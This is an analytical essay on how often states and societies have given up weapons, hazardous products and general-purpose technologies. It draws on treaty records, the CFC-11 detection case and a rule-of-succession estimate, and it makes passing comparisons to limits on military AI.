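Governments have mostly tried to give up weapons together, by treaty, because an army that gives up a weapon alone may have to fight an enemy that kept it. A country can close its nuclear power stations alone more easily, since it can burn gas or import electricity instead. Some weapons treaties have held for decades, even when they banned weapons that armies had already used on a large scale, but states have kept to them far more often when the weapon was still new or rare.

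A weapons treaty can ban governments from using, possessing or making a weapon, and each ban needs a different kind of check. Use is the easiest to detect, because an attack leaves victims and debris, and the enemy has a strong incentive to publicise them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, had no inspectors. A government can hide a stockpile, so a ban on possession works better if members must declare what they own and let outsiders watch them destroy it. Production is hardest to check when the same equipment also makes civilian products such as pesticides or vaccines.

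Few treaties provide for such checks. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only two major agreements outside nuclear arms control since the Second World War with verification requirements: the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and a since-abandoned treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. States have sometimes relied on their own observations instead. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of fleets without providing for verification, perhaps because nobody could build a battleship in secret.

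### How many bans have held

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) listed 44 attempts to control weapons, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They counted an attempt as successful if it restrained how states developed, produced, deployed or used the weapon. They set no numerical threshold and accepted some violations. Their verdicts fall into five groups.

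| Outcome | Attempts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Successful, or generally successful with exceptions | 25 | Blinding lasers; chemical weapons since 1993 |
| Partly successful | 4 | Incendiary weapons; exports of missiles |
| Held for a time, then ended | 6 | Size of navies, 1922–36; medium-range missiles, 1987–2019 |
| Failed | 6 | The crossbow; submarine attacks on merchant ships |
| Unknown | 3 | Ancient bans on poisoned arrows |

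Twenty-five of the 41 attempts with a known outcome (61%) succeeded. Two of the 25 no longer look like successes. Scharre and Lamberth included the limits on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, but New START, the last treaty that set them, has since expired, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out. They also wrote that the Tokugawa shoguns "effectively prohibited production" of firearms, but Japanese smiths went on making them. Counting these two as failures lowers the share to 56%.

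Attempts to restrict weapons succeeded much less often when armed forces already had the weapons in quantity. Of these 16 attempts, only five (31%) have held, compared with 18 of the other 25 (72%). The five covered Germany's saw-backed bayonet, the use of gas in battle, stockpiles of chemical weapons, antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions. The 11 that failed, lapsed or only partly worked covered crossbows, firearms (in Japan and in England), submarines (twice), battleships, landmines under an earlier treaty, incendiary weapons, medium-range missiles, long-range nuclear weapons and conventional forces in Europe.

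Which cases count as already widespread is debatable. If nuclear tests and biological weapons are included, the share rises from 31% to 39%. Two of the five successes concern the same weapon, gas. The bayonet is a minor case. Germany withdrew it unilaterally after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers they caught with one.

Both percentages probably overstate how often states give up weapons. The list leaves out weapons that nobody seriously tried to ban, such as the ordinary rifle. It also includes some easy promises, such as keeping weapons off the moon.

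### Weapons that tolerate regulation

In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015), the legal scholar Watts looked for traits that explain why some weapons are easier to restrict. He did not calculate a success rate. He found that states resist bans on weapons they have already deployed widely, though he called such weapons "by no means prohibition proof". He thought effectiveness was probably the most important trait. States have rarely given up a weapon that reaches enemies nothing else can reach, or one that might win a war.

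States have also been more willing to ban weapons that cause wounds field hospitals cannot treat, such as those whose fragments do not show up on X-rays. Public disgust can help get a weapon banned, and campaigners can create that disgust, as they did with landmines. But weapons that threaten the existing military order have nearly always been used in battle, despite efforts to stop them by those who stood to lose. The church banned the crossbow in 1139, when it threatened mounted nobles, and Britain tried to ban the submarine, which threatened its navy.

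Blinding lasers are the clearest example of a ban that came before deployment. In 1995 states agreed not to use lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used one in combat. According to Watts, the US Army had at least ten laser weapons in development at the time, but they seem to have been meant mainly to disable optical sensors. The ban still allows lasers that dazzle soldiers temporarily, so armies gave up little.

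Watts called the link between early action and success tenuous, because states seldom develop weapons that obviously break the laws of war. Negotiators can also guess wrong about a new technology. In 1899 they banned shells designed to spread poison gas but not gas released from canisters, a gap that Germany exploited in 1915. Scharre and Lamberth concluded that early bans work better when they forbid an intended effect, such as permanent blindness, than when they specify technical details.

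### Rules that collapsed in wartime

Scharre and Lamberth found that states usually complied with bans on an entire weapon but broke rules that allowed it in some circumstances and not others. Submarines show why such rules are hard to follow. Naval law let captains sink enemy warships without warning, but they had to warn a merchant ship and get its crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to give the warning lost its main protection, and it had no room for the merchant crew.

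German submarines mostly followed these rules at the start of the First World War. But Britain had armed its merchant ships and told their captains to fire on any submarine that was clearly pursuing them. Germany declared a war zone around the British Isles in February 1915. After two years of intermittent restraint, it announced unrestricted submarine warfare in January 1917. Treaties in 1930 and 1936 repeated the old rules without solving the problem. In December 1941, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

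Limits on bombing failed in a similar way. A 1907 agreement forbade attacks on undefended towns, but Germany justified bombing Warsaw in 1939 by arguing that the city was defended. Germany and Britain at first tried to hit only military targets in each other's territory, but their bombers were too inaccurate to spare civilians. On 24 August 1940, several German crews lost their way at night and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Germany began the Blitz. The Royal Air Force later estimated that more than 20 German cities were at least 40% destroyed.

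Yet neither country dropped gas on the other's cities. Scharre and Lamberth explain the difference with an argument from the economist Thomas Schelling. Enemies who cannot negotiate can still settle on a rule if it is simple enough for each to guess that the other will choose it. "No gas" is simple enough, but "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom. Commanders could also keep gas in central stores, so a lost bomber crew could not use it by accident.

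Two treaties applied different kinds of rule to landmines. A 1980 agreement allowed armies to lay mines near towns if they took precautions such as marking the minefields, but many armies ignored it. The complete ban of 1997 worked much better, although most of its members were willing to give up mines.

Scharre and Lamberth apply the same reasoning to AI. They think a "no AI" rule for war would be as unworkable as a 19th-century promise of "no industrialization", but that states might agree to ban particular military uses.

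### Chemical weapons

On 22 April 1915, German troops at Ypres in Belgium opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas towards the French and British lines. Britain and France protested, but both sides were soon firing gas shells and had used 66 million by the end of the war. Gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1% of the war's dead, partly because soldiers soon had protective equipment.

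The Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas but not its production, and many governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind. The main powers all had chemical weapons when the Second World War began, but none used them on any scale in battle against an enemy that could retaliate with them. Japan used gas against China, which had no chemical weapons, and Germany murdered people with gas in the Holocaust.

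Governments agreed to give up their stockpiles 68 years after the Geneva Protocol, in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans possession and production as well as use. Members must declare their stocks and destroy them under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. Workers in Kentucky destroyed the last declared munition on 7 July 2023 (OPCW, 2023). The OPCW reported that month that its inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes.

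Inspectors can count only what governments declare. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, the OPCW and many governments have accused Russia and Syria of keeping secret stocks and using them. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the treaty. Before the convention, Egypt used gas in Yemen in the 1960s, and Iraq used it extensively against Iran in the 1980s. Most victims of chemical attacks since 1918 have had little protection and no comparable means of retaliation.

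Even so, for more than a century armies have used far less gas than they did in 1918, so the fall is large and long enough to count as a strict reversal. The condition about substitutes is harder to meet, because for many purposes armies had other weapons that worked as well as gas. In 1940, for example, Britain expected explosive bombs to work better than gas against German troops landing on its beaches. It planned to use gas mainly against ports that the enemy had captured, where dockworkers would have no masks.

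### Biological weapons

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it to. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then banned their development, production and stockpiling, but did not set up inspections. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where a permanent member can veto any investigation.

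The Soviet Union, a permanent member of the UN Security Council, signed the Biological Weapons Convention while building a new generation of biological weapons in a huge secret programme that continued into the 1990s. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, officially a civilian research organisation. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged only in 1992 that the military was responsible.

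Cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention is hard to detect because the same fermenters can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons. The convention also allows research on defences, which may require small amounts of the germs used in weapons. Negotiations to add inspections collapsed in 2001, after the United States rejected the draft. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* compares this problem to the difficulty of checking limits on military AI, and warns that agreements without credible verification may add little to anyone's security.

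Scharre and Lamberth still rated the convention as generally successful. No army is known to have used biological weapons on a large scale since the Second World War, so the rating seems fair for use. It is generous for possession and production, because one of the convention's two most powerful members violated it for about 20 years.

The case counts against the argument that competition stops states from giving up useful weapons. The United States did without biological weapons for decades while the Soviet Union expanded its supply, and it suffered no obvious harm. But American leaders did not know the scale of the Soviet programme, had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and doubted that biological weapons would be reliable in battle.

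### Landmines

Antipersonnel mines explode when someone steps on or comes near them, and they can kill long after a war ends. By the mid-1990s, more than 110 million were in the ground in 68 countries, according to Scharre and Lamberth. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbade members to use, make, store or transfer them. By 2022, 164 countries had joined, and states had destroyed or removed from their arsenals more than 53 million mines.

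The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whom Scharre and Lamberth quote, argued that a ban is hard to call successful if most of the world ratifies it but the countries that make or use the weapon do not. The landmine treaty partly meets that standard because many of its members had owned mines, but the largest military powers kept theirs.

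In 2025 five European members of the treaty banning antipersonnel mines decided to leave, citing the threat from Russia. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025). Each withdrawal took effect six months later. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel* reported that these were the first withdrawals in the treaty's history. The treaty had 166 members in December 2025. After the five left and Lebanon joined, it had 162, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

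The five countries that left the treaty were only 3% of its members, but they had the strongest reasons to want mines. They are the five European Union members that border Russia. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty, but its border is short. A ban's record can look excellent for decades if few of its members face an invasion.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal does not take effect while a country is at war. In July 2025 it announced that it would instead suspend the treaty, a step the treaty does not allow, according to Human Rights Watch. Russia had already used mines extensively in Ukraine. Ukraine has since made and used its own, including 3D-printed mines that drones can drop, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

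Some of the countries that left the treaty are preparing to adopt mines again. Poland plans to buy almost 15 million from domestic manufacturers, and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028, The National reported. Together, these equal about 30% of all the mines that states had given up by 2022. The United States has also reversed its earlier limits on mine use, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*.

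Mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10% more than in 2024. This increase is poor evidence that the treaty is failing among its members, because the two countries with the most casualties, Myanmar and Syria, never joined it.

The 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, has faced similar pressure. By 2022 no signatory had used them, and 29 had destroyed all their stocks. But Russia and Ukraine, both outside the treaty, have used them in their war, and Lithuania left the treaty in March 2025.

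### Countries that gave up nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and committed every other member not to acquire any. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 25 to 30 that many people around 1970 expected within a few decades.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas counts about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered, and finds that they abandoned most of them. If each was in a different country and nine led to today's arsenals, between 71% and 76% ended without lasting weapons. That rate includes even programmes that never went beyond early studies. Sweden and Switzerland, for example, explored building a bomb and stopped well before they had one. Such decisions are cases of non-deployment, and some were easier to make because the materials and unwritten skills were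 hard to acquire.

The rate is much lower for countries that finished building their own nuclear weapons. Ten have done so, and only South Africa has given them all up. It had built six by the end of the 1980s and then dismantled them. By then Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the white minority government expected to lose power. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up nuclear weapons in the 1990s, but they had inherited them from the Soviet Union, and Russia kept control of the launch codes.

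The nuclear powers have cut their combined arsenals from roughly 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 now. But a country can cut its arsenal by four-fifths and still have enough to destroy any enemy's main cities, so such cuts are weak evidence that it would give up its last hundred warheads.

### Whether states only give up weapons they do not need

A sceptic could explain most of this record by saying that armies give up weapons that are of little use to them, and that treaties merely confirm what generals have already decided. Gas did not decide the First World War, biological weapons are unreliable, and nobody had yet built an arsenal around blinding lasers when they were banned. The nuclear powers have kept the weapon they value most, and Russia's neighbours returned to landmines once they feared an invasion. Watts came close to this view when he suggested that bans on chemical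 and biological weapons may reflect the weapons' ineffectiveness as much as the suffering they cause.

Scharre and Lamberth agreed that military value matters most but argued that it isn't the only factor, because otherwise far more armies would use gas. Even the threat of gas forces enemy troops into masks that make it harder to see, breathe and shoot. Blinding lasers would also be useful, and many countries could build them. In their view, states hold back from using gas partly because of the suffering it causes and partly because they fear that an enemy would respond in kind.

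The political scientist Richard Price argued in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that moral rules can restrain armies independently of self-interested motives such as fear of retaliation. He pointed out that many new weapons disappoint at first, but armies usually work to improve them. The 1899 ban, however, had marked gas as illegitimate before anyone had used it on a large scale, and armies that regarded it as abnormal put less effort into preparing to use it. In his view, the taboo was part of the reason gas was of limited use.

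In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald examined why the United States had not used nuclear weapons since 1945, even against enemies that had none, as in Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. Fear of direct nuclear retaliation cannot fully explain these cases. She found that American leaders had increasingly come to see nuclear weapons as unacceptable, or at least believed that the public and their allies did.

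Later evidence suggests that the nuclear taboo may be weaker than Tannenwald thought, at least among the public. In 2013 Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published a survey experiment in which Americans chose how to destroy a terrorist laboratory. When nuclear and conventional weapons were equally likely to succeed, about a fifth preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed, about half did. Respondents do not carry a president's responsibility, but the result suggests that many people's objections to using nuclear weapons depend on having a good alternative.

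Price and Tannenwald have a stronger case about use than about possession. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam but kept thousands of them, and the main powers kept large stocks of gas long after 1925. A desperate government can go back on a promise not to use a weapon, but if it has destroyed its stock, it has to rebuild it first. Military value therefore seems to explain more about what states keep than about what they use.

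Five of Russia's neighbours recently left the landmine treaty in response to the Russian threat, but all five have stayed in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Either stigma or military usefulness could explain the difference, because gas carries a stronger stigma than landmines and would probably also do less to stop an invasion.

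## Hazardous products withdrawn from use

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), leaded petrol and asbestos had far more users than any banned weapon. By the 1970s CFCs cooled most household refrigerators, almost all petrol contained lead, and builders used asbestos in roofs, pipes and fireproofing. All three turned out to harm people. Governments have since removed nearly all CFCs and leaded petrol from daily life, but miners still dig up almost a million tonnes of asbestos a year.

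### Chlorofluorocarbons

CFCs do not burn and are barely toxic, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators and later in aerosol cans, insulating foam and electronics cleaning. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, which shields the ground from most ultraviolet light. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys CFCs, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules, because the reactions regenerate it.

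Ozone depletion by CFCs was still only a prediction when the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. In 1985, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Public health experts warned of more skin cancer and cataracts, and of damage to crops (IISD, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 2025).

Regulators had few companies to deal with. The American company Du Pont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and a few other large chemical firms made most of the rest. These firms could also expect to sell whatever replaced CFCs. Du Pont had opposed controls for years, but it accepted the idea of an international limit in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs.

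The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required industrial countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Members tightened it as the evidence grew, and rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996. Members also agreed not to buy CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later not to sell to them. A country that stayed out would therefore lose suppliers and customers, whereas staying out of a weapons treaty may give a country an advantage. The economist Scott Barrett considers these trade limits the main reason almost every country joined.

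Poorer countries got ten extra years and, from 1991, a fund that paid the added cost of switching. China and India had refused to join without such money, and both had joined by 1992.

Production of ozone-depleting substances fell from more than 1.8 million tonnes in 1987 to about 45,000 tonnes in 2010, according to UNEP, the UN's environment programme. UNEP now puts the phase-out at 99%. Most of the remainder is hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which companies adopted as substitutes because they damage ozone less.

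### How scientists traced illegal CFC-11

Governments report their own CFC production under the Montreal Protocol, and these reports can be wrong. But CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere and last for decades, so scientists can estimate global emissions from measurements taken at stations on remote islands.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found a discrepancy. Governments had reported almost no production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, since 2006. Its concentration fell by 2.1 parts per trillion a year between 2002 and 2012, but by only 1.0 a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. To estimate emissions from such measurements, scientists add what the atmosphere destroys in a year to the change in the amount it contains:

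E = B/τ + ΔB.

E is yearly emissions, B is the amount of CFC-11 in the air, ΔB is the change in that amount over the year, and τ is the gas's average lifetime, here 57.5 years. The concentration was about 230 parts per trillion, and each part per trillion is about 23,000 tonnes, so the air held roughly 5.3 million tonnes, of which about 92,000 broke down each year. The total was falling by only 23,000 tonnes a year, so the world must have been releasing about 69,000. Montzka and colleagues' full calculation gave 67,000 tonnes a year for 2014–16, 13,000 more than the average for 2002–12.

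Changes in air circulation can slow the destruction of CFC-11, and simulations suggested that they might account for up to half of the apparent increase. However, they could not explain why the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%. Old foam also leaks CFC-11, but the rate of leakage would have had to double in 15 years to explain the increase. Autumn air samples from Hawaii also showed CFC-11 rising and falling with industrial chemicals from eastern Asia, which it had not done before 2012. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11 without reporting it.

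Stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma were close enough to pick up individual plumes. Researchers used weather data to simulate where the plumes had come from (*How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, Dialogue Earth). *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) reported that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, with the increase mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This explained at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. Researchers could not locate the source of the rest because much of the world has no suitable station nearby.

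*Blowing It* (2018), by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, presented evidence that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces were using CFC-11. Producers and traders told investigators posing as buyers that most Chinese foam makers still used it because it was better and cheaper, according to Firstpost's *Factories in China still using illegal ozone-depleting CFCs*. Chinese authorities then reported arrests, seizures and demolished plants, but the amounts of CFC-11 they found were tiny compared with what air measurements implied, according to the science news service idw.

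The American atmospheric agency NOAA (2021) reported that global CFC-11 emissions fell by 26% between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, and seemed to be back at their earlier level. Montzka told CIRES, a research institute in Colorado, that the treaty appeared to have passed a major test. Foam made during the violation may still hold as much as 112,000 tonnes of CFC-11, which will leak out slowly. Even so, outsiders detected the violation within about six years, whereas the Soviet Union hid much of its biological weapons programme for two decades.

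### Leaded petrol

According to Chemistry World, a team at General Motors discovered in 1921 that a little tetraethyl lead improved engine performance by preventing "knock", in which fuel burns too early and can damage the engine. The danger to workers was soon obvious. In 1924 dozens of workers at a Standard Oil refinery went to hospital, some with convulsions, and five died.

The company that sold tetraethyl lead, a gasoline additive, suspended sales in 1925. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban but recommended further study, and sales resumed in 1926. For the next four decades, the industry itself paid for most of the research on the additive's health effects.

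Leaded petrol began to decline in the United States because of rules on other pollutants. To meet new exhaust limits, manufacturers fitted catalytic converters to most new cars from 1975. Lead ruins these converters, so the government required larger filling stations to sell unleaded petrol as well. Drivers could still buy leaded petrol for their old cars, and the market for it shrank as they replaced those cars. Meanwhile, researchers found that even low exposure to lead could harm children's intelligence. Regulators cut the permitted amount of lead in petrol by about 90% in the mid-1980s and banned it in fuel for road vehicles from 1996.

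Refiners replaced lead mostly by upgrading their plants to make petrol that resists knock without it, and partly by adding other substances, such as ethanol. In the 1990s, the World Bank estimated the extra cost at a cent or two per litre. That was a small increase for drivers, but state refineries in poor countries still had to find the money for new equipment.

In 2002, 117 countries still used leaded petrol, according to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). A UNEP-led partnership gave technical advice and invested in refinery upgrades. In Ghana, blood tests showing high lead levels strengthened the government's resolve. Local oil dealers and lead producers resisted. In 2010, the British arm of Innospec, a maker of the additive, pleaded guilty to bribing Indonesian officials to win contracts for it.

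Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars. Its energy ministry had planned to sell it until the end of 2021, but stocks ran out in July, according to Fuels and Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline*. The Independent's *UN hails end of poisonous leaded gas use in cars worldwide* (2021) reports that the "official end" UNEP declared applied to cars. Many small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

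### Asbestos

Asbestos is a group of minerals with strong, fireproof fibres that damage the lungs when inhaled. A British government study in 1930 found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the asbestos textile workers it examined. By the 1960s, researchers had firmly linked the fibres to cancer.

US asbestos use fell from 803,000 tonnes in 1973 to only about 50 tonnes in 2025, according to *Asbestos*, an annual summary from the US Geological Survey (Flanagan, 2026). Almost all of that fall happened without a general ban. In 1973 a federal appeals court ruling in an insulation worker's case opened the way for modern asbestos lawsuits, according to *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026). The threat of compensation claims gave manufacturers a strong reason to change materials. They turned to substitutes such as cellulose fibre, plastic pipes and fibreglass shingles, which EARTH Magazine's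 *Mineral Resource of the Month* lists.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to ban most uses of asbestos in 1989. An appeals court threw out most of the rule in 1991 because the agency had not shown that it had chosen the "least burdensome" option, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA To Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge* (2025). Congress removed that requirement in 2016. In 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still in significant commercial use. Imports of the fibre stopped that May, but most chlorine plants that rely on asbestos have until 2029 to replace it, and the others have until 2036.

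In June 2025 the EPA said it would reconsider parts of the ban. It dropped the plan a few weeks later after an outcry from opponents of asbestos, according to the Star Tribune's *Trump administration pulls back on plans to rewrite Biden-era asbestos ban*. On 19 November 2026 the appeals court dismissed every challenge to the rule because no challenger had shown that the rule harmed it or its members. The ban stands, but the judges did not decide whether it was lawful. National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* notes that another panel of the same court had recently struck down a rule on a different chemical made under the same law. The asbestos rule leaves in place the asbestos already inside buildings.

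World use has fallen more slowly. According to Flanagan, it was about 2 million tonnes in 2000 and 930,000 tonnes in 2025. EARTH Magazine wrote that use had already halved since the American peak in 1973, which implies roughly 4 million tonnes in the early 1970s and a total fall of about three-quarters. The latest figure may be too low. USGS's *Asbestos* (2025) put world use at 1.1 to 1.4 million tonnes a year over the previous decade and forecast that it would stay there. IBAS, which campaigns against asbestos, reported in *A Peek behind Russia’s Asbestos Curtain* (2026) that early data had understated recent Russian output.

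Dozens of countries have banned asbestos, including all members of the European Union. Russia, China, Kazakhstan and Brazil mine nearly all the asbestos still produced, much of it for cement roofing and pipes in Asia. Brazil's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that mining, selling and using asbestos were unconstitutional, and upheld the decision in 2023. But the state of Goiás then gave the industry five more years, starting only when the country's one producer agrees a closure plan with the state. The producer had not agreed a plan by September 2025, and it mined about 150,000 tonnes that year.

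### Why the three products fared differently

| | CFCs | Leaded petrol | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from first strong evidence of harm to near-elimination | 36 years (1974–2010) | 97 years (1924–2021) | Not reached after 96 years (since 1930) |
| Producers | A few large chemical companies | A handful of additive makers, supplying many refineries | Mines, now almost all in four countries |
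| Cost of substitutes | Often higher at first, though some users saved money | A cent or two per litre, plus new refinery equipment | Low for many uses, but often higher for cheap roofing |
| Detecting continued use | Air samples show global emissions, but finding the source takes nearby stations | A simple test of fuel from the pump | Laboratory tests of individual materials |
| Remaining use | A few exempted uses, and old foam and equipment | Small piston-engined aircraft | About 930,000 tonnes a year |

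How long each withdrawal took depends on what counts as strong evidence. Leaded petrol took about 40 years to remove if we count from the research on children in the 1970s, which is about as long as CFCs took.

Whether producers had something else to sell after a ban seems to have mattered more than how few producers there were. Du Pont could make the chemicals that replaced CFCs, and oil companies could sell unleaded petrol to the same drivers. A company that owns an asbestos mine has no replacement to sell. Russia, Kazakhstan and other countries have repeatedly blocked proposals to add chrysotile to the Rotterdam Convention, which would only require exporters to get the importing country's informed consent.

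Whether the harm crossed borders also mattered. CFCs released anywhere thin the ozone layer for everyone, so rich countries had a selfish reason to pay for the phase-out in poor ones. Asbestos mostly harms people who work or live near it, so a country that has banned it gains little from a ban elsewhere.

### Whether substitutes did the work

A sceptic could say that these products disappeared because substitutes cost little more, and that the bans only confirmed a change already under way. American asbestos use is good evidence for this view, since it had almost vanished before any general ban took effect. Aerosol makers also gave up CFCs easily because other propellants were cheap.

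The usual reply is that regulation created the substitutes, or at least brought them into use. Du Pont looked for alternatives to CFCs in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when new controls seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Some electronics companies found they could clean circuit boards more cheaply without CFCs, but only after the treaty forced them to look for alternatives.

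The statistical evidence on leaded petrol is better. In a 2003 study of several hundred American refineries between 1971 and 1995, Suzi Kerr and Richard Newell found that refineries were more likely to install equipment that replaced lead when the limits on lead became stricter. Having a substitute had not been enough to end the use of lead, since General Motors knew in the 1920s that ethanol also prevents engine knock.

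CFC-11 is even stronger evidence against the sceptical view that such products would have disappeared without a ban. If the traders in China told the truth, CFC-11 was still cheaper and better for making foam 30 years after the Montreal Protocol, so market prices alone would not have removed it.

But the exemptions support part of the sceptic's argument. The Montreal Protocol allowed CFCs in asthma inhalers until manufacturers had an alternative. Small aircraft kept leaded fuel because many of their engines had no approved replacement, and American chlorine plants got years to replace their asbestos. Regulation can create demand for a substitute and speed up its development, but in these cases governments usually waited for a substitute before they banned an important use.

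None of the three is a strict reversal, because the substitutes did most of the same jobs about as well. CFCs and leaded petrol are not cases of ordinary replacement either, because the law forced many users to switch to something that cost more. In each case governments removed one product from a much larger technology. Chemical companies went on making refrigerants, drivers bought different petrol, and builders used other materials, much as a ban on one use of AI would leave the underlying models available for other uses. Governments never tried to make people give up refrigeration, driving or building, so these bans offer little evidence about what would happen if they did.

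## How often reversal has happened

Refrigeration, driving and building all continued after the bans on CFCs, leaded petrol and asbestos. To see whether people have ever given up anything so widely used, we can check what happened to each technology on a list of general-purpose technologies.

*Economic Transformations*, by Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, lists 24 general-purpose technologies, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. The table below uses the book's dates for the technologies up to printing. The later dates are rough estimates of when each technology became common in the leading economies, and the outcomes are also judgements.

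| Technology | Date | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Domestication of plants | 9000–8000 BC | Still in use |
| Domestication of animals | 8500–7500 BC | Still in use |
| Smelting of ore | 8000–7000 BC | Still in use |
| Wheel | 4000–3000 BC | Regional loss, later re-adoption |
| Writing | 3400–3200 BC | Regional loss, later re-adoption |
| Bronze | 2800 BC | Replacement by iron in tools and weapons |
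| Iron | 1200 BC | Still in use, mostly as steel |
| Waterwheel | Early Middle Ages | Replacement by steam engines, turbines and electric motors |
| Three-masted sailing ship | 15th century | Replacement by steamships |
| Printing | 16th century | Still in use |
| Factory system | 1820 | Still in use |
| Steam engine | 1830 | Replacement by turbines and by electric and petrol motors, largely by 1930 |
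| Railway | 1850 | Still in use |
| Iron steamship | 1870 | Replacement by steel ships with diesel engines, largely by 1950 |
| Internal combustion engine | 1910 | Still in use |
| Electricity | 1920 | Still in use |
| Motor car | 1920 | Still in use |
| Mass production | 1920 | Still in use |
| Aeroplane | 1950 | Still in use |
| Computer | 1970 | Still in use |
| Lean production (making goods with minimal stocks and waste) | 1980 | Still in use |
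| Biotechnology | 1990 | Still in use |
| Internet | 1995 | Still in use |
| Nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) | Not yet common | Not yet widely diffused |

None of the 24 technologies has undergone a strict reversal worldwide. Sixteen are still in use, and five have been replaced by successors. Whole regions lost the wheel and writing for centuries, and nanotechnology has not yet spread widely.

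Even the five technologies that fell out of wide use, which are the most likely exceptions, gave way to something better or cheaper that did the same job. Iron replaced bronze, for example, and its ore was far easier to find than the tin that bronze required. Merchants kept using the three-masted ship on ocean routes until the iron steamship arrived, and Bekar and colleagues found no earlier substitute for it. Some technologies still in use have also lost large parts of their former market to replacements. Farmers replaced most draught horses with tractors, and most American rail passengers switched to cars and aeroplanes.

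### What zero out of 24 implies

One standard way to estimate a rate from a record with no reversals is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the 18th century. It assumes that, before anyone looks at the cases, every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After s reversals in n cases, the estimated chance that the next case will be a reversal is

(s + 1)/(n + 2).

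With no reversals in 24 cases, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next case is a reversal at 1/26, or 3.8%. The rule starts from a high chance of reversal, 50% before any cases are counted. A common alternative, which treats rates near 0% and 100% as more likely than those in between, gives 2%.

The true rate of reversal could plausibly be as high as 11.7%, the one-sided 95% upper bound. This comes from the same calculation used earlier for an invented set of 20 technologies. If each of the 24 technologies here had an 11.7% chance of reversal, the chance of seeing no reversals would be (1 − 0.117)^24, or about 5%.

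Both figures change a good deal with the choice of cases.

| Cases counted | Reversals | Rule of succession | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 24, worldwide | 0 | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| 15 of the 24 | 0 | 5.9% | 18.1% |
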